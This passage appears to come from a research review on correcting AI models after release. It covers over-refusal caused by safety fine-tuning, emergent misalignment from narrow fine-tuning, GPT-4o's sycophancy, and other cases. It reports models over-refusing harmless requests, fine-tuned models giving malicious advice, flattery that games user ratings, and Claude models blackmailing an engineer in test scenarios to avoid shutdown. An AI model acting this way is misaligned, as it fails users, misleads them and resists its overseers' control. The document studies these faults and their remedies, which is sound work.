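Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, took the answers into account. For each look-alike, they computed two gradients, $g_{\text{help}}$ for a helpful answer and $g_{\text{refuse}}$ for a refusal. Let $m$ be the logarithm of the refusal's probability minus that of the helpful answer. If $\bar g$ is the combined gradient from harmful prompts and their refusals, one training step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes $m$ by about

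$$\Delta m\approx\alpha\,(g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}})\cdot\bar g$$

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$, so training on harmful prompts tends to make the model also refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. The gradients from harmful prompts were also very similar to one another, probably because refusals are repetitive, while those from harmless prompts pointed in many directions. The effects of many refusal examples therefore add up, which may be why 1,000 of them among 20,000 ordinary examples had such a large effect.

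### Harmless words in harmful requests

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" is harmful because of "fake", but the training example pairs all of its words with a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless wording. It used GPT-4o to rewrite each harmful training request with the harm removed. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving them legally.

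After fine-tuning on refusals alone, a Llama 3 model refused all of these harmless versions. When the training data also included ordinary questions with helpful answers, the model refused 71% of the harmless versions and 45% of looser versions that kept the general idea but dropped details such as the filing cabinet. Before fine-tuning, it had refused less than 4% of either kind.

They then compared two kinds of harmless training data. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions with answers. The other was a set of 248 examples matched to the harmful ones in the same way as the filing-cabinet request. The model was a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, so it started out answering almost everything.

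| Share refused | Before | Refusals + 22,000 general examples | Refusals + 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database (SQL) questions | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench look-alikes | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |

With general examples, the model refused nearly all the mathematics problems. With matched examples, it refused almost none of them, using about one-ninetieth of the data, but it still refused most of the harmless OR-Bench requests that resemble harmful ones and failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests. The general examples did much worse here than in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which also used Alpaca, and the reason is unclear. Differences in the models, the refusal data and the weight given to refusals in the loss may all have contributed.

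The training method also mattered. When Xue and colleagues taught refusals to the same model by reinforcement learning, again with Alpaca, it refused none of the mathematics problems and only 6.7% of general requests. Reinforcement learning had similarly preserved unrelated skills in the previous section's experiments. But the model still refused 98.5% of the harmless OR-Bench requests that resemble harmful ones.

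### Teaching the model to tell the two apart

The remedy in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* is an extra stage before refusal training. It uses 250 look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts, and works on the vectors that represent them at a middle layer of the model:

1. Take pairs of prompts and compute the cosine similarity of their vectors.
2. If both prompts are of the same kind, pull the vectors together until their similarity reaches about 0.75.
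3. If one is harmful and the other a look-alike, push the vectors apart until their similarity falls to about 0.25. Pairs that are further from their target get a stronger push.
4. Keep the layers after this one fixed.

This stage uses contrastive learning, which trains a model on whether inputs belong together rather than on what to answer. It took less than a minute per model. The usual refusal training follows. If the contrastive stage has worked, a training step on a harmful prompt will have less effect on how the model responds to harmless prompts that look similar. The measured gradient similarity between the two kinds of prompt did fall substantially.

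The researchers compared this with adding XSTest look-alikes, paired with helpful answers, to the refusal training data. The table gives the average share of look-alikes that each model refused on four other test sets. It leaves out XSTest because the training used those prompts.

| Model | Refusal training only | Look-alikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
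| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% |

(The paper gives two different OR-Bench results for the smallest model with the contrastive stage, and the table uses the worse one.) The contrastive stage roughly halved over-refusal compared with adding look-alikes, and the models stayed about as safe on harmful prompts. But it had its own side effects on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred its replies to those of the model with only refusal training in 46% of comparisons.

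Adding look-alikes had little chance to work in this comparison because XSTest has only 250 of them, which made up about 1% of the training data. Chen and colleagues tested this method more fairly, with 100 look-alikes among 500 examples. They also started from chat models that already refused too much, which is closer to correcting a deployed model. The table shows the share of look-alikes that the models failed to answer, averaged over five test sets.

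| Model | Before | Look-alikes added | Contrastive stage first | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 14.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 38.1% | 14.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.0% | 16.0% | 18.6% | 10.3% |

Here, adding look-alikes more than halved over-refusal on both Llama models. The contrastive stage no longer had a clear advantage. It did better in seven of the 15 combinations of model and test set and worse in eight. Its earlier advantage may therefore have come mostly from giving the simple method too few look-alikes.

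Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, did best on all three models. It finds the ten main directions in the gradients from harmful prompts and removes them from the gradients of harmless look-alikes. It leaves the harmful prompts' gradients unchanged, since weakening them could make the model less safe. It also includes a contrastive loss. None of the models' scores on general tests fell by more than a percentage point. However, all three models are old and have at most 13 billion weights. The look-alikes used in training also came from three of the five test sets, although the test prompts themselves were different.

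### Emergent misalignment

The effects of narrow training on bad conduct can spread much further than refusals do. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first published in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman.

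On a selected set of such questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning they were malicious or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because the models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

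These researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, so their experiments show how far a narrow lesson can spread but not what corrections usually do. The control experiments are more informative about corrections. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same for correct advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, while incorrect advice in any of them led to broad misalignment.

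Fine-tuning on good examples can still cause other damage, such as making a model less coherent. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on good answers as a control. The share of incoherent replies to general questions rose from 1.1% to 10.7% after training on good code and to 9.6% after training on good security advice. It was 0.7% after training on good medical advice.

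The apparent intention behind the training answers matters as well as their content. The same insecure code did not have this effect when users in the training data asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model then gave some misaligned answers. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. A harmless-looking correction could therefore have effects its developers don't intend. Harmless quirks can spread too, as OpenAI found with a habit of mentioning goblins (see the next section).

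As with factual corrections, similarity to the training data affects the spread. When Betley and colleagues asked for replies formatted as Python code, like the training answers, misaligned answers became more common. Even models that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions showed it in this format, so a test that doesn't resemble the training data can miss the problem.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect on many models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Mild misalignment appeared even when only a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three-quarters of the code was insecure. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because another model scores the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports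 that the rates can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well would fit the training examples perfectly, and so would a model that has become malicious in general. As in Ye and colleagues' argument, the examples don't determine which model results, so the outcome depends on which one is easier for training to produce.

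Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that a model already has the broad solution from pre-training. It learns from books and websites to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of insecure code and so lowers the training loss, but it also makes the character's other behaviors more likely.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features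 in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that narrow training uses internal directions the model already has. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned in only one area, and is a more stable solution. Similarly, correcting the mistake in the two-weight model took a much larger weight change when the neighbor had to stay the same.

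Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether varying the learning schedule could avoid this. They found no strong runs that stayed better aligned in general while fitting the narrow data equally well. Such a solution may exist, but they did not find it by changing the schedule alone.

Another theory, that fine-tuning erases the model's safety training, can be at most part of the explanation. Betley and colleagues also found misaligned answers in a model that had only been pre-trained, and Wang and colleagues found them in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, says the reason narrow data generalizes so broadly is still contested.

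### Restoring a misaligned model

The effects of good examples might spread widely, as those of bad ones can. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 6,000 insecure coding answers, then fine-tuned it again on good coding answers. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, although it was unrelated to the insecure code.

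The repair was less complete than it appears from these figures. After further training, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another area apparently suppressed the broad misalignment but removed less of the original bad behavior. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misaligned behavior hadn't returned to their original level even after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues claim only that light fine-tuning can fix this type of misalignment.

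In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a reason to be careful with such results. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to restore the model, and the repair at first looked lasting because the second round of bad advice no longer misaligned it.

However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the restored model again. The model may have partly learned to associate good behavior with long answers. The GPT-4o result would be more convincing if it passed the same check.

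### Keeping a lesson narrow

Developers who want to change one kind of answer can take steps during training to try to keep the change from affecting other answers. Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice, with the goal that it would learn the bad answers in each area without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Bad examples are useful here because they make any spread easy to see.

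| Method | Misaligned, same area | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.7% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Penalty for changed predictions | 19.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Penalty for changed internal vectors | 36.0% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| Adding an "evil" vector during training | 22.8% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 34.6% | 11.5% | 14.0% |
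| 5% random good examples | 35.5% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected good examples | 36.3% | 1.0% | 13.4% |

The figures are averages over the four areas. An ideal method would leave the first column unchanged and bring the other two close to zero. The penalty for changed predictions uses the KL divergence between the old and new models on the training examples themselves. It therefore limits the intended change as well as its spread, and the model learned only about half as much. In a separate test, the researchers changed the meanings of arithmetic signs, so a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning reached about 30% accuracy or more on these problems, but with the penalty accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so the problem seems to arise when the right answers differ sharply from the model's existing predictions. KLOD's version of the penalty,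 which leaves out the right answer, might avoid this.

Mixing in good examples was the only approach that consistently preserved the lesson and greatly reduced its spread. To select them, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well aligned and misaligned models predict each candidate answer:

$$s=\frac{\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}}-\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

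Here $\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's loss on the answer, $\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from distorting the score. A high score means that misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the aligned model does, so training on it counteracts misalignment. The researchers left out refusals, which scored highly but made the model's replies less coherent. None of the misaligned models had trained on the area being tested, so developers can use the method without knowing in advance what will go wrong there.

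In both the emergent misalignment and refusal experiments, the examples that helped were similar to the questions at risk. This may explain why general examples helped with emergent misalignment, while in the refusal experiments 22,000 general examples failed and 248 matched ones worked much better. Emergent misalignment shows up on general questions, which general examples resemble. Over-refusal is worst on requests that share wording with harmful ones, and a general collection seldom contains such requests.

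Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training data instead. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and without any added instruction it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already made Spanish likely, so training did little to change the model's usual language. This fits the Outlandish experiments, in which surprising words spread more than predictable ones.

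The same idea works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. Their models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The method was less effective on Kaczér and colleagues' small model, as the table shows. Developers have to name the side effect in advance, and the suppressed behavior can return. For example, an inoculated model still gave misaligned answers when its instructions included "You write insecure code", a phrase that had not appeared in its training.

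Penalties aimed directly at misalignment can fail in a similar way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two earlier penalties that failed because the model learned to produce the same behavior through other internal directions, in one case by the second pass through the data. The paper's method removes a whole set of directions instead of penalizing their use, and the misalignment had not returned after a second pass.

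## What happened when companies corrected live systems?

Companies have described several faults that they corrected in products already in use, but these corrections were not controlled experiments. The companies often changed several things at once and judged the results themselves, so it is hard to tell how much difference each change made. The two faults that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described in most detail also came from broad training, not from fine-tuning on single corrected examples. The accounts are more useful for learning how quickly each kind of fix works and which problems it leaves unsolved.

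### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

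An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.30 more reward than a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, so training starts to favor it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the quickest way to reduce the harm, but it has not published measurements of how well this worked. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

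A rollback restores old weights, so it needs no training. But it removes whatever was good in the update, and it can only fix mistakes that the older version didn't make, so it couldn't teach a model that Andy Burnham is prime minister.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default, and some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

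### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had put the update through its usual release tests.

| Test | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No release test for sycophancy |
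| A/B test | A small share of users try the new model, and the company compares ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on users' ratings, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to get high ratings through flattery will also do well on such a test.

OpenAI writes that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had not explicitly included it in the hands-on testing. It released the update despite the testers' doubts because users responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to validate users and set up an internal channel to discuss its sycophancy. If their account is right, the company's main mistake was to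 trust the users' response over its own staff, and wider testing would have solved only part of the problem.

### Goblins

The second OpenAI fault was harmless but harder to remove. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increase did not look alarming at first, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

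OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training problems that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

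That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, though, goblins and gremlins became more common without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so some spread is unsurprising. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a verbal habit that earns rewards in one setting can end up in the general training data. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with unexpected raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

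OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers fell. It also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. These two steps deal with the cause but only help models trained afterwards. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

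For GPT-5.5, OpenAI resorted to overriding the habit with a written instruction in Codex, its coding tool. The instruction banned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) notes that it appeared twice in the same prompt. In May, the article's writer was still getting remarks such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin" while using ChatGPT to prepare a presentation. This suggests that the habit was still in the weights about six months after OpenAI first noticed it, though it is only one person's experience. Because it happened in ChatGPT, it doesn't show that the Codex instruction failed.

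### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google's best-known correction is an override that lasted for years. In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labeled him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". A Google engineer replied to his public complaint within an hour and a half, according to NDTV, and the company removed the label and the ability to search for it as a temporary measure. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that Google also promised longer-term work, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

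More than two years later, Google Photos still lacked the "gorilla" label. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, while searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" worked well. Google confirmed that it was blocking the four terms.

In 2023, the block seemed to cover more animals. The New York Times tested the app on 44 images for *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), and the app now also failed to find baboons and orangutans. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labeling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

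The override quickly stopped the offensive label, but it also removed the right one from every real photograph of a gorilla. In the terms used for retrained models, each of those is a negative flip. Google evidently thought the trade worthwhile, and so did Margaret Mitchell, a founder of its Ethical AI group, who supported removing the label "at least for a while". If one offensive label does as much harm as a million correct gorilla labels do good, the classifier would have to be wrong less than once in a million times before restoring the label made sense. (The ratio is invented, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs a very low error rate.)

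Two former employees told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people, and that too few employees had tested the feature before release. Google said it had since diversified its image data. Because the label stayed off, users couldn't check whether the classifier had improved. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, the company's image-search tool, it returned pictures of other gorillas without naming the animal, so the software could apparently recognize one.

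A block on words can also be easy to get around. In August 2026, a Google Photos user reported that searching his pictures for "weed" and "cannabis" failed, while "hemp" found the ones he wanted. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) suggests that a safety filter was responsible, so Google was probably not correcting a mistake, but a list of forbidden words misses any synonym that isn't on it, whatever the list is for.

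### Instructions that went too far

In two cases from 2026, companies tried to change a model's style. In April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its answers in the programming tool Claude Code, the company used training, product changes and a new line in the system prompt. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between the model's actions to 25 words.

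Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal tests had found no harm from an instruction about length in the prompt. While investigating complaints about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the instruction made both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 worse at coding, with a 3% drop for each. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it. Deleting it was easy, but the other remedies were still needed to reduce the model's wordiness.

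Finding the cause took longer than fixing it because two other changes had affected Claude Code that spring. One was a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, and the other was a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general decline.

OpenAI had a similar problem with names. In September, some users complained that ChatGPT began almost every answer with their name. After the release of GPT-6.2 in November, others complained that it never used their name. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that the company had "overcorrected" and announced another fix in December. OpenAI had tried to make an earlier model use names less often, but it is unclear whether through training, a written instruction or both. ChatGPT's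 replies to some users mentioned instructions to avoid their names, but such replies are weak evidence of a model's actual instructions.

### Training on copies of a failed test

Anthropic has also described correcting a fault through training, and this account does include controlled comparisons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious fix. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved properly.

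| Training examples | Amount of text, tokens | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on near-copies of the test helped surprisingly little until the answers explained why the model was behaving well. The last dataset looked much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It worked as well as the largest set of near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of behavior. Answer quality mattered a great deal, and misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which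 Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, received the narrow remedy. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In the terms used for factual corrections, the remedy had high reliability but poor generality. Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful, because a good score may no longer be much evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's rules.

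This correction was much slower than a rollback or a new instruction, because it reached users only through new models.

### Changes to release testing

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when the evidence was hard to quantify. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might make the model less capable, the company releases it gradually.

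These measures should catch repeats of known faults, but new kinds are harder to test for. OpenAI learned of the goblins from people rather than from a falling test score. Users complained about the model's tone, and a safety researcher who had run into a few of the creatures asked colleagues to count them. Tests can also miss more serious faults. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal the severe misalignment that Claude Mythos 5 later showed in a cybersecurity incident. The company searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. Such reasoning is less common in Anthropic's newer models, which the company tentatively attributes to broader changes in training.
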